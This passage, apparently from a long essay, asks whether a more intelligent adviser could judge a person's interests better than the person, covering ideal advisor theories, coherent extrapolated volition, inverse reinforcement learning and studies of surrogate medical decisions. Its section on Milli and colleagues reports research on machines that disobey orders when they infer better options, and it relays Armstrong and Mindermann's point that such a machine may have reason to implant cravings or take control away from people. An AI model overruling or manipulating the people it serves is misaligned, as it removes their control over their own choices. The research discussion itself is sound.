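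Norlin replies that whether real people would care about their adviser's wishes is an empirical question. Beaulieu (1997) argues in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that people's motives include ideals about what kind of person to be. If the tactless man would like to be considerate, he has a reason to listen to his kinder self. This argument doesn't apply to a man who has no such ideal, and it is hard to deny that he too might be better off with friends who could tolerate his company.

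Shemmer notices a different gap. The informed self must adjust its wants to suit the actual person, but the theory does not explain how. Suppose the informed self has developed a fine palate and wants expensive wine. It knows that the actual person would not enjoy the wine enough to justify the price, so it does not want her to want the wine. But that judgement already relies on an idea of what benefits her, which the theory was meant to supply. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent doesn't help, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone.

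The adviser might also change in ways that the information permits but does not require. In Shemmer's example, the informed self has a religious conversion and wants the actual person to convert too, even though converting would be unreasonable for that person. Shemmer therefore allows only advice that the adviser could justify, at least in principle, to someone the person has good reason to trust. He thinks this is the best interpretation of Railton's theory, but he also thinks the resulting notion of a person's good falls short of what we ordinarily mean by well-being.

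An outside adviser that knew every fact about the teacher, including what each possible version of her would want, would also need a standard for deciding what to advise her.

### Experiences that change what a person values

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot make some of life's largest choices by imagining how they would like each option. She asks readers to suppose they could become vampires. Friends who have done it say they love it, but humans cannot know what being a vampire is like, and becoming one would change what they care about. Paul thinks having a first child is similar, because it teaches parents something they could not have learned any other way and often changes what matters most to them.

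A more intelligent adviser could help with the lack of knowledge, for example by predicting from similar people's experience how a new parent would feel. The change in values is a harder problem. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist describes someone who knows that they will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single. It can also happen that a person will prefer whichever option they choose. Suppose the adviser predicts that if the teacher takes the drugs and loses the feeling in her fingers, she will come to love gardening and be glad she accepted, and that if she refuses, she will go on playing and be glad she refused. Both predictions could be correct without showing which future is better for her, because each is better by the standards she would have if she chose it.

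Comparing how strongly the two future selves would approve may mislead an adviser. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, points out in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* that if he were addicted to heroin he would think heroin was a great idea, but that this gives nobody a reason to feed it to him now. He would rather judge the future experiences by his present values, including how much he now values satisfying desires he does not yet have. This rules out heroin, but it also leaves the decision to the values of someone who has not yet had the experience, which was Paul's original worry. Paul suggests that people in this position ask themselves whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

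### Asking a superintelligence what people would want

Yudkowsky was defending his own 2004 proposal, which applies the idea of an ideal adviser to all of humanity. He suggested that the first AI able to improve itself into a superintelligence should aim at our "coherent extrapolated volition". He described this as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up farther together, to the extent that those wishes converge (quoted in Muehlhauser and Helm 2012, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*). Designers would give the AI a method for working out what to value instead of a list of values, an approach Bostrom calls "indirect normativity".

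An indirect method is appealing because any list would probably leave out something important. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a genie that will enforce one moral theory throughout the universe, exactly as stated. If told to maximise pleasure, the genie would fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible.

Yudkowsky explains the basic method with a glass of bleach that someone mistakes for water. An AI that simply gave people what they were about to choose would hand over the bleach. Instead, the AI would:

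1. build a model of how the person makes decisions;
2. separate what the person values from what the person believes;
3. replace those beliefs with its own, more accurate ones;
4. run the model again and see what it chooses.

The model would then choose water. In the music teacher's case, the second step is much harder. Her dread of numb hands is partly a prediction about how she would feel and partly an expression of her love of playing. If the AI treated all of her dread as a mistaken prediction, it would disregard something she values.

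*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* argues that Yudkowsky's proposal can escape some objections to ideal advisers because it is meant only to find out roughly what is good for people, not to define it. A method for doing this could still be useful if it sometimes gave the wrong answer, whereas a wrong answer would refute a definition. This is a fair defence if the errors are small, but nobody yet knows how to tell whether they would be.

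The post takes more seriously Sobel's objection that there would be too many advisers, since a person's informed selves at 30 and at 70 might disagree. It suggests a method inspired by Bostrom, in which the AI simulates several versions of the person and has them vote and make trades, as in a parliament. But voting does not always produce a winner. Suppose three versions of the teacher consider the full course of drugs, a milder course and no drugs:

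| Version | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 30 | Full course | No drugs | Milder course |
| At 50 | No drugs | Milder course | Full course |
| At 70 | Milder course | Full course | No drugs |

Two of the three versions of the teacher prefer the full course to no drugs, two prefer no drugs to the milder course, and two prefer the milder course to the full one. Whichever option the parliament picks, a majority would prefer another. Trading could break the deadlock if the versions cared more about some comparisons than others. Muehlhauser and Helm are hopeful about this kind of problem because neuroscientists have found that the brain encodes the strength of preferences as well as their order. Someone would still have to decide which versions of the teacher to include in the parliament.

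The problem of distance between the actual and the informed self also arises on a larger scale. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt successfully and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to know how a mathematical game behaves on a very large board. If enough knowledge would turn the hunter-gatherer into the scientist, it is doubtful that the scientist's wishes reveal what was good for the hunter-gatherer. Muehlhauser and Helm list other open questions, including whose values the AI should extrapolate, by what method, and how far they would converge. Greater intelligence might help answer the last question, but the first two need at least provisional answers before the AI can start extrapolating.

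### Is each person the best judge?

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that people usually judge their own interests better than others do, because each person cares most about their own well-being and even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. But in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he doubted that people judge well when they make irrevocable decisions about what will be best for them in the distant future.

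People have drawn several different claims from Mill's idea. Goodin (1995), in *Liberalism and the best-judge principle*, distinguishes four:

- **Only judge:** A person's interests are whatever that person says they are, and others can only predict the verdict.
- **Sole liability:** Others might judge better, but the person's own judgement should count because only that person will suffer from a mistake.
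- **Sole responsibility:** Others might judge better, but judging their own interests is each person's own responsibility, and so are the consequences.
- **Best judge:** People usually judge their own interests more accurately than anyone else does.

Even observers of ordinary intelligence can judge what is in another person's interests, so the claim that each person is the only judge of their own interests is false. Goodin distinguishes saying "I want this", which makes a demand, from saying "this is in my interests", which gives other people a reason. To understand that reason, they must be able to judge for themselves why the thing matters. For example, someone who knows how much a friend values hiking can realize, before the friend does, that living near open country would be good for him.

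The claims about liability and responsibility already allow for an outsider who knows better, so a much cleverer observer does not undermine them. Goodin objects to the liability claim because one person rarely bears all the consequences of a mistake. A driver who misjudges a gap while overtaking, for example, also injures the people in the oncoming car. On responsibility, he cites evidence that many people will accept a worse outcome to avoid blame for a bad one, so making them responsible may distort their judgement. Even if autonomy is a reason to let people judge for themselves, he thinks it is no reason to make them do so against their wishes.

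But Goodin accepts the liability argument for benefits that people can get only by seeing them as benefits. John Locke argued against forced worship on the ground that only sincere belief could save anyone. Likewise, a friendship gets a poor start if someone makes up with you because their lawyer recommended it. Even an adviser with perfect judgement could not provide such benefits without first persuading the person.

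The best-judge claim is the one that greater intelligence could overturn. Goodin thinks it already fails when people persuade themselves that they never wanted something they lack the will to pursue, when they misjudge probabilities, and when they neglect their distant future. He expects public officials to do better because, like Conly's legislators, they are not subject to these pressures. A superintelligence could share that advantage. Whether it judged better than the teacher would then depend on how much it knew about her. Mill's second reason would fail only if the superintelligence could know her feelings and circumstances as well as she does.

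### Choosing a career

An adviser can discover what is good for someone only if there is already an answer. Some philosophers think that in certain cases the person's own choice creates the answer, and they often use the choice of a career as an example.

Suppose that at 22 the music teacher could have become either a musician or a lawyer. A superintelligent adviser could have told her how likely she was to make a living at each, what the daily work was like and how similar people had fared. It could also have ruled out a career as a surgeon if she had been considering one and fainted at the sight of blood. But suppose she knew all this and still judged that neither music nor law was better for her than the other.

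Even if neither career was better for her, the two need not have been equally good. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have both used a test to show this. If two options are equal, a small improvement to one makes it better than the other. So if the careers had been equal, an extra $1,000 a year from the law firm would have made law the better choice. Yet she could naturally feel that the extra money didn't settle the choice. Chang says that such options are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. She thinks a person in this position can create a reason to prefer one option by committing to it.

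Commitment also changes a person's circumstances. By 45 the teacher has trained her ear, has pupils who rely on her and cares whether they play in tune. She would lose all of this if she switched to law, so music is now the better career for her, though it was not at 22. Raz's account helps explain the change. He thought a person's well-being depends largely on success in worthwhile goals the person has adopted.

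A sceptic could reply that one career was better all along and she couldn't tell which. If, as far as she knew, either career might have been better by the equivalent of $20,000 a year, an extra $1,000 would not have settled the question. More information would help to show whether she was merely ignorant or the careers were on a par. If she was ignorant, smaller and smaller bonuses should have become decisive as she learned more, but if the careers were on a par, $1,000 should still have made no difference. Railton allows that an ideal adviser might find several sets of wants equally appealing, but he notes that people who differ markedly about careers typically differ in their beliefs too, which suggests that full information might make their desires more definite.

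It is also doubtful that the choice has to be the person's own. Some people enter a profession their parents picked and come to love it. If the adviser had enrolled the teacher in law school, she might have committed herself to law just as fully. So commitment, rather than the original choice, may be what makes a career good for someone. An adviser might be able to predict which career she was more likely to commit to, and she would have been wise to listen. But if the careers were on a par, this would have been a prediction about what she was going to make of her life, and would not have shown that one career was already better for her.

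Some goals are not worthwhile even when a person is wholeheartedly committed to them. If Scanlon is right about achievements, someone who devoted forty years to breaking cheese-eating records would have achieved very little, and an adviser could have told them so at the start.

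## Can a clever observer work out what people want from what they do?

An adviser could ask the music teacher what she cares about or watch what she does. If she crosses town every Sunday to play in a quartet, she presumably likes playing. Economists have long inferred preferences from choices in this way, and since 2000 computer scientists have worked on the same problem, which they call "inverse reinforcement learning". They represent what a person wants as a reward function, which gives each action or outcome a number, and look for the function that best explains the person's behaviour. An adviser that misreads someone's wants will often misjudge their interests too, although satisfying those wants may not always be good for them.

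The method can work well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system that learned from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Using what it learned to recommend routes improved their overall quality by 16 to 24 percent. But travellers have fairly similar aims and make the same kind of choice repeatedly, whereas the teacher will decide about chemotherapy only once.

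### A machine that may disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a simple case in which a person gives orders to a machine. The person knows their own preferences but sometimes gives the wrong order. The machine's only goal is to satisfy those preferences, which it has to infer from the orders. It can follow each order or do something else.

In the model, each option has several features, and the person gives each feature a fixed weight. Suppose a woman is choosing between two flats. She cares about cheapness, a short commute and being near her sick mother, with weights of 1, 1 and 3. Flat A scores 3, 3 and 0, so it is worth 6 to her. Flat B scores 1, 1 and 3, so it is worth 1 + 1 + 9 = 11, and she ought to choose it.

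Milli and colleagues assume that people are "noisily rational". The probability that a person orders an option is proportional to exp(value/β), where β measures how prone they are to error. Someone with a β close to zero almost always orders the best option, and someone with a very large β orders at random. In between, people make large mistakes less often than small ones. The woman would choose flat B about 92 percent of the time with a β of 2, and 62 percent of the time with a β of 10.

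The authors then define the autonomy advantage, which is what the person gains on average if the machine acts on its own judgement:

autonomy advantage = expected reward from acting on the inference − expected reward from obeying

If the machine has worked out the woman's weights exactly, it always takes flat B, which gains her 5 whenever she would have ordered flat A. With a β of 2 she makes that mistake 8 percent of the time, so the machine's average advantage is about 0.4. With a β of 10 it is about 1.9.

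Milli and colleagues prove that a machine with the right model and correct initial beliefs does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, though it may do worse on a particular day. Obeying is always one of its options, so it departs from an order only when everything it has observed suggests that another option would be better for the person giving the orders. The people who err most eventually benefit most from such a machine, because their orders leave the most room for improvement. However, it learns more slowly from them because their orders are poorer evidence of what they want, and it would learn nothing from orders given at random.

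The paper also reports simulations with ten options at each step and ten features. The weights and scores were drawn from a standard normal distribution, and β was set to 2. The machine used whichever weights made the person's past orders most probable. As the orders accumulated, its advantage rose towards the maximum, and it ended up obeying only when the person ordered the best available option.

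This result supports the view that a clever observer could come to judge better than the person it observes. The machine starts out knowing nothing about the person's preferences, learns them from imperfect orders, and ends up choosing better than the person does. But the proof assumes that the machine knows which features the person might care about.

### What the machine leaves out

When Milli and colleagues gave the machine fewer features than the person cared about, it disobeyed more often than it should have, and the person was sometimes worse off than if it had simply obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. The machine became more obedient than it would have been with the correct list, but it still eventually reached the maximum advantage over simple obedience.

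The flats show how an omission can do this. Suppose nobody has told the machine about the woman's mother, and it assumes that she gives cheapness and a short commute weights of 1 each:

| | Cheapness | Short commute | Near her mother | True value | Value in the machine's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Flat B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 11 | 2 |

The woman orders flat B. The machine treats this as a slip and takes flat A, expecting to leave her 4 better off, but it leaves her 5 worse off. Flat A is better on both of the features the machine knows about, so the machine would choose it however much it computed. Changing the weights wouldn't help unless they could be negative, and it's reasonable to rule that out because hardly anyone wants a flat for its high rent or long commute.

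More data could make matters worse. If the machine also estimated β from her orders, it would count each choice of a flat near her mother as another mistake, conclude that she was very prone to error, and expect to gain a lot by overruling her. Its model is misspecified, meaning it leaves out or misdescribes something the truth depends on, so more data does not correct it.

Milli and colleagues propose a way for the machine to detect that features are missing. It obeys the first ten orders whatever they are. For each one, it finds the weights that best explain that order alone and checks whether the ordered action would be the best choice under those weights. This should almost always be true if the list of features is complete, so if the check often fails, the machine is probably missing some features and should keep obeying. In the simulations, a machine with this check did better than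 one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

The check would catch the mistake about flat B, because no weights of zero or more could make the machine recommend it. But if flat B had scored 4 for its commute instead of 1, the machine could explain her choice by giving her commute more than twice the weight of cheapness, and it would not detect the mistake. If it then had to choose between a flat that scored 3, 1 and 3 and another that scored 0, 3 and 0, it would pick the second for its shorter commute, even though that flat is worth 3 to her and the first is worth 13.

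The check also gets weaker as the model includes more features. In a simulation like the paper's, with ten options and weights that can be negative, a machine that knew nine of the ten features could find weights to explain practically any order of the options, so it would almost never discover that it lacked the tenth.

A machine can also be wrong about which options a person considered. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020), a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught his eye, without noticing a cheaper packet that had more peanuts. A robot that assumes he saw both will infer that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Freedman and colleagues simulated several kinds of mistake about people's options and found that the typical mistake didn't change the robot's course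 of action, but in the worst cases the robot inferred the opposite of what the person preferred.

### How wrong a model can be

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out how far people's behaviour can depart from an observer's assumptions before even an observer with unlimited data infers the wrong preferences. An observer who assumes that people always choose the best option has no margin for error. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can be somewhat wrong and still learn which course of action is best by a person's own preferences, provided that in every situation the person takes the best action more often than any other. To learn how the person would rank all the possible courses of action, the observer must have the noisy rule exactly right, except for the value of β.

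This condition allows for random mistakes but not for habitual ones. Suppose a woman smokes twenty cigarettes a day, throws her cigarettes away every January, and is smoking again by February. If she really wants to quit, then smoking, the action she takes most often when she has a craving, is a mistake. An observer who assumed she was noisily rational would conclude that she wanted to smoke, and would grow more confident with every packet she smoked.

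The observer also has to know how much she discounts the future. Suppose a cigarette gives her 1 unit of pleasure now and contributes to an illness in twenty years. If the observer assumes that she discounts the future by 5 percent a year, her smoking implies that she would rate that harm at less than 2.8 units if it came today. If it assumes 10 percent, the limit is 8.2 units. So someone who hardly minds the illness might smoke the cigarette, but so might someone who minds it a great deal and cares less about the distant future. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models can guarantee the right answer if the discount rate is wrong. They use a strict standard, under which exactly the same behaviour must best satisfy both the inferred wants and the real ones, and they expect small errors about the discount rate to do only limited damage.

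A model that fits a person's behaviour well may still be wrong about what the person wants. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), one widely used model of noisy choice can fit any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. It will therefore produce a reward function even for someone who doesn't choose in the way it assumes. In an extreme example from Rawat and Rust, the observer sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This fits the behaviour perfectly but can give wrong predictions when circumstances change. An adviser on chemotherapy needs to know what the teacher would want in circumstances she has never faced.

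### Wants and errors that fit the same behaviour

All of these observers assume some rule that connects wants with behaviour. Ideally, they would learn the rule and the wants together, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't reveal both. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function, which represents what a person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner would produce that behaviour from those wants.

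The smoker's behaviour fits at least four explanations:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| To smoke, and to enjoy the first cigarette after a break | Well | A supply of cigarettes |
| To be free of cigarettes | Badly, because cravings defeat her | Help with stopping |
| To avoid smoking and everything else she seems to pursue | As badly as possible, every time | Preventing whatever she tries to do |
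| Nothing | By fixed routine | Nothing |

Each explanation predicts the same smoking and failed attempts to quit. Watching her for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation. They conclude that without further assumptions, an agent that acts on one of these explanations can't rule out harming her at least half as much as its worst possible mistake would.

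Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the explanation that she wants nothing and follows a routine is very simple, since it needs little more than a description of her behaviour. Reversing both what she wants and how she chooses also adds very little to the program. An explanation in which she wants to smoke and chooses well is therefore about as simple as one in which she hates smoking and always does what she will hate most.

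The authors also argue that the true explanation is more complicated than these absurd ones, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. This part of the argument is weaker, and they present it as a conjecture. If people really have something like wants and a faculty for pursuing them, the shortest program that generates their behavior might represent both. Even then, the reversed explanation would be almost as short, so simplicity is only a slight reason to reject it, and which version is shorter may depend on the programming language.

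An observer that can influence people has a further problem, because someone who buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement may seem to have wanted it all along. Suppose that, on a scale of 0 to 100, the smoker can satisfy her real wants to a level of 50. A machine could give her a new craving that is easy to satisfy completely, but this would lower the satisfaction of her real wants to 49. If it assigned a 5 percent chance to the new craving being what she truly wants, its expected score would be 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 49 ≈ 51.6 for changing her and 50 for leaving her alone. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this as the darker side of Milli and colleagues' argument, since a machine with good reason to overrule irrational people may also have reason to take control away from them.

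Greater intelligence would help an observer predict what the smoker will do, but these explanations make the same predictions. To choose between them, the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, for example that it is a mistake to give in to a craving one regrets. They compare this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some extra premise.

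### Speech, biology and shared assumptions

Yet people work out what others want all the time. Nobody who had watched the smoker try to quit every January would think she wanted to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. If so, a machine could use the same assumptions, and researchers have recently tested several ways of supplying them.

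One way to narrow the possible explanations is to assume a limit on how badly people choose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) starts from a stated bound on how far a person's behaviour falls short of the best, and discards every reward function under which it would fall further short. This would rule out the idea that the smoker always does the worst thing possible. But someone has to choose the bound. A tight bound implies that she wants to smoke, while one loose enough to allow for addiction may not rule out either of the sensible explanations.

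Another approach, used in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), is to learn from data how people's behaviour relates to what they want. This removes the need to guess which mistakes people make, but it requires examples in which someone already knows what the person wanted. The programmer of a simulated robot knows its goal, but a researcher studying smokers would have to decide whether to believe what they say they want.

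Believing what people say is often the easiest way to narrow down the explanations. The smoker's statement that she wants to quit is itself behaviour, so in principle it fits all four, but most of them become very implausible if we assume that people usually mean what they say about their own lives. In the flat example, one sentence about her mother would also have given the machine the missing feature. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model used a person's instructions to work out which aspects of a scene mattered, and a robot arm then needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier methods that also used language.

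People also share a sense of which reasons are plausible. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Anyone would guess that the student liked Brown's small classes, not its earlier place in the alphabet, but a standard statistical model treats both as possible reasons. They had a language model list reasons for choosing between pairs of moral dilemmas or films, and condensed these into ten dimensions for each topic, such as privacy or emotional depth. They then had about 900 people make 20 choices each, and tried to predict the choices they had set aside for testing.

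Using the ten meaningful dimensions instead of ten random ones improved accuracy by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Random dimensions are a weak comparison, though. Ten dimensions from a standard statistical method, which had no information about what counts as a sensible reason, did about as well as the meaningful ones for films and only somewhat worse for dilemmas.

Some participants also saw the model's guesses about them in plain English and could correct them. When they could only keep or delete each guess, accuracy rose by a further 4.5 points for dilemmas but did not improve for films. When they could rate each dimension on a five-level scale, it rose by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. The film participants who could only keep or delete guesses still clearly preferred the description of their tastes that took their deletions into account. So people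 can prefer a description of what they want even when it is no better at predicting what they choose.

These gains show that shared assumptions help an observer predict choices from little data, but not that the observer can separate wants from mistakes, because Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their models against what people chose. A model that predicted every cigarette the smoker had would score perfectly whether or not she wanted them.

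Biology might help with that, since two people who behave identically may use different mental processes. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his were stronger, and she decides to stay in. Perhaps she wants his money and has calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she loves him, wants to flatter him by losing, and has judged from his confidence that he will win. Her choice is the same either way, but someone who could read her mental process would see whether it relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, and whether she aimed to win or lose.

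The variable names in a computer program might show what each variable represents, but brains have no such labels, so a scientist has to work out what each pattern of activity represents, usually by comparing it with what people say and do. This comparison relies on some of the assumptions that the biology was supposed to replace, though it may need fewer of them. If the same brain process drove cravings in thousands of smokers who said they wanted to quit, that would be some evidence about a smoker who had never said whether they wanted to.

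An observer can rely on shared assumptions only to the extent that people share them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a study in which people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, though some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Most people would agree that the smoker's relapses are mistakes, but they might well disagree about whether the music teacher refuses chemotherapy out of love for the cello or an exaggerated fear of numb hands. An observer that learned its assumptions from all of them would also learn their disagreements.

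## Are more intelligent or better-trained people better judges of other people's interests?

A stroke could leave the music teacher unable to speak just when her doctors need to know whether to put her on a ventilator. The law in most American states would then direct them to a surrogate, usually a close relative, whose task is to make the medical decisions she would have made. To measure how well surrogates do this, researchers describe an illness to a patient who can still answer, ask what treatment she would want, and separately ask her surrogate to guess her reply.

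Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their earlier review of 16 studies that tested how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. The studies included 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who gave 19,526 paired answers about 151 scenarios. In one, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke, and the question is whether doctors should try to restart her heart if it stops. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly about 68 percent of the time, while random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right about half the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin whom the law would have appointed.

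Several studies found that physicians did even worse than relatives. Physicians understand comas and ventilators far better than most families do, and qualifying as a physician takes fairly high intelligence, so neither medical training nor general ability seems to be enough. But the relatives had known the patients for much longer, so training and ability may still help. A fairer test would compare people who knew the patient equally well.

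Comparing relatives with more and less schooling comes closer to answering this question, though schooling is only a rough guide to intelligence. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) asked 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over what their partners would want at the end of life, and found no significant difference in accuracy between people with more and less education. An American study of 300 pairs by Sulmasy in 1998 did find a difference, according to *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024). The odds of a correct guess were 1.5 times as high if the surrogate had finished high school, which is equivalent, for example, to a rise from 60 to 69 percent correct.

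In the same study, surrogates who had experience with life-sustaining treatment had 0.41 times the odds of guessing correctly as those without it. If surrogates without that experience were right 70 percent of the time, those with it would be right 49 percent of the time. Aristotle would have expected experience to help. Perhaps these surrogates were thinking of how someone else had fared on a ventilator, or of how hard it had been to watch.

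Surrogates are also poor judges of their own accuracy. More than 80 percent of the people in Meier and colleagues' survey thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but the share who gave exactly the partner's answer ranged from 35 to 81 percent, depending on the question. More confident people were somewhat more accurate. Those who said they knew their partner's general wishes very well matched 0.66 more answers out of eleven, on average, than those who said they did not.

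### Does it help to talk about it?

Shalowitz and colleagues found that discussing patients' preferences beforehand had not made surrogates more accurate. A 2008 study of 2,750 couples, which Clayton and colleagues also summarise, suggests one reason. When patients had talked about their wishes, their spouses were less often unsure about them but were wrong just as often.

Some later trials had better results, perhaps because trained staff guided the conversations. Song, Manatunga and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis*, recruited 426 pairs of kidney patients and surrogates. At some clinics a health worker led each pair through a conversation of about an hour, while the other clinics gave usual care. Two weeks later, 61 percent of the pairs offered the conversation agreed about the goals of care in each of two scenarios,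 compared with 50 percent of the other pairs.

Some of that gain may have come from the patients. Song and colleagues counted a pair as disagreeing if either person answered "I am not sure", so a conversation that helped a patient make up her mind could raise agreement without making the surrogate more perceptive. Agreement in the comparison group also rose, from 39 to 50 percent, which suggests that just being asked the questions may start people talking.

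Needle, Friebert and colleagues (2022) studied 126 teenagers and their families in *Effect of the Family-Centered Advance Care Planning for Teens with Cancer Intervention*. Three weekly planning sessions roughly tripled the odds that a family would stay in close agreement with the teenager over the following year, though the difference was no longer statistically significant at 18 months. In a Swiss hospital trial, *Advance care planning for the severely ill in the hospital*, surrogates or doctors knew the patient's wishes in 62 percent of cases after planning sessions and in 30 percent without them. In a smaller Portuguese trial, *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion* (Martins, Sousa and colleagues, 2022), agreement rose on 8 of 12 questions after a doctor-led discussion and on 3 of 12 without one, but with only 58 patient-surrogate pairs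 the differences could have been due to chance.

On balance, a careful conversation about particular situations probably helps, though the effect may fade. It helps by giving surrogates information rather than by making them more intelligent.

### A rule that has never met the patient

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested whether a patient's treatment choices can be predicted without knowing the patient. They used published surveys of the American public to derive a simple rule, the "population-based treatment indicator". It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterward, and will refuse it otherwise. Where a scenario gave no figures, the rule relied on whether the description sounded hopeful or bleak.

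In the scenarios with enough data for a comparison, the rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases and surrogates in 78.4 percent. Surrogates are usually right in 68 percent of cases, and they probably did better here because the scenarios were easier, with many involving familiar things such as comas and resuscitation. Anyone who can understand a prognosis can apply the rule in a few seconds, without having met the patient. So relevant data can substitute for both intelligence and closeness to the patient. If a highly intelligent adviser predicted patients' wishes better than their families did, that might be because it had better data.

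*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues, 2013) allows a similar comparison. The researchers asked 200 emergency patients what they would want after a stroke, and asked the people with them to guess the patients' answers. Two of the four choices were about treatment and two were about joining a research trial. The last column of the table, calculated from the published answers, shows how often someone would have been right by always naming the more popular option.

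| The choice | Surrogates right | Always guessing the popular option |
|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| The drug or a trial with fixed odds of each treatment | 74% | 78.5% |
| The drug or a trial whose odds shift towards the better treatment | 49% | 58% |

In every row, the surrogates would have been right more often if they had ignored what they knew about the patient and guessed the popular option. This comparison slightly favors the popular option, because nobody knew beforehand which one it would be, and in the last row it was not obvious. But it shows that a high score can be weak evidence of how well surrogates know a patient's wishes. Their 96 percent accuracy on stroke treatment mostly reflected the fact that almost everyone wants it. In the last row, they did no better than chance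 but still rated their certainty at 7.5 out of 10 on average.

A rule that assumes everyone wants what the majority wants is wrong about everyone in the minority. Suppose that 75 of 100 patients would refuse to be kept alive in a hopeless coma and 25 would want it. The rule would be right about only the 75 who would refuse. Relatives who were right about 60 of those patients and 15 of the others would also be right about 75 in total, including 15 whom the rule gets wrong.

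Shalowitz and colleagues hoped to reduce such errors by adding characteristics found to predict preferences, such as age or religion, and researchers have since tried to do this with AI. How much this would help depends on what information the data include. If most people with the music teacher's cancer accept chemotherapy, a rule based on her age, sex and diagnosis would probably predict that she would accept it too, but her sister, who has heard her practise every day for years, might predict that she would refuse.

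### What patients say they want and what is good for them

These studies all score surrogates against the patient's stated preference, which may not match the patient's interests. A patient might say that she would rather die than use a wheelchair because, like many people, she underestimates how well she would adapt. If her brother predicted that she would accept treatment, the researchers would mark him wrong, though he might have judged her interests correctly.

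How often a surrogate agrees with a patient's answers is an imprecise measure of how well the surrogate judges the patient's interests. Suppose patients' answers match their real interests 80 percent of the time, and a surrogate agrees with those answers 68 percent of the time. If the surrogate disagrees only when the patient is right, the surrogate judges the patient's interests correctly just 48 percent of the time. If the disagreements include every case in which the patient is wrong, the figure is 88 percent. We cannot tell from the studies of surrogate accuracy where in that range a surrogate falls.

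Surrogates often aim at something other than what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 percent of surrogates, mainly white, educated American women, gave more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in Britain to imagine an illness that would be fatal without a burdensome treatment. If the treatment failed, it would leave the patient bedbound or unaware. Participants accepted the treatment for their partner at a chance of success about five percentage points lower than they predicted their partner would accept. They may have thought that living was better for their partner than their partner realised, or they may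 not have wanted to lose them.

The scenarios were also hypothetical. Patients may want something different once they are ill, and Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse in real cases, when they are grieving and have complicated medical facts to take in. Under that stress, a calm outsider might have an advantage that would not show up in these studies.

### Intelligence and reading strangers

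Surrogate studies rarely measure intelligence, and surrogates differ in how well they know the patient. Psychologists avoid both problems by giving people an intelligence test and asking them to judge strangers from the same photographs, videos or voice recordings. In one widely used test, participants watch short clips of a woman and choose which of two descriptions fits what she is expressing.

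*Intelligence and interpersonal sensitivity* (Murphy and Hall, 2010) combined 38 samples of this kind, with 2,988 participants. The average correlation between intelligence and accuracy was 0.19, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.23. If both scores follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two people picked at random is the better judge of strangers about 56 percent of the time. So intelligence helps, but not by much. The true relation is probably somewhat stronger, because the tests are imperfect and many samples were of college age, and students differ less in intelligence than the public does.

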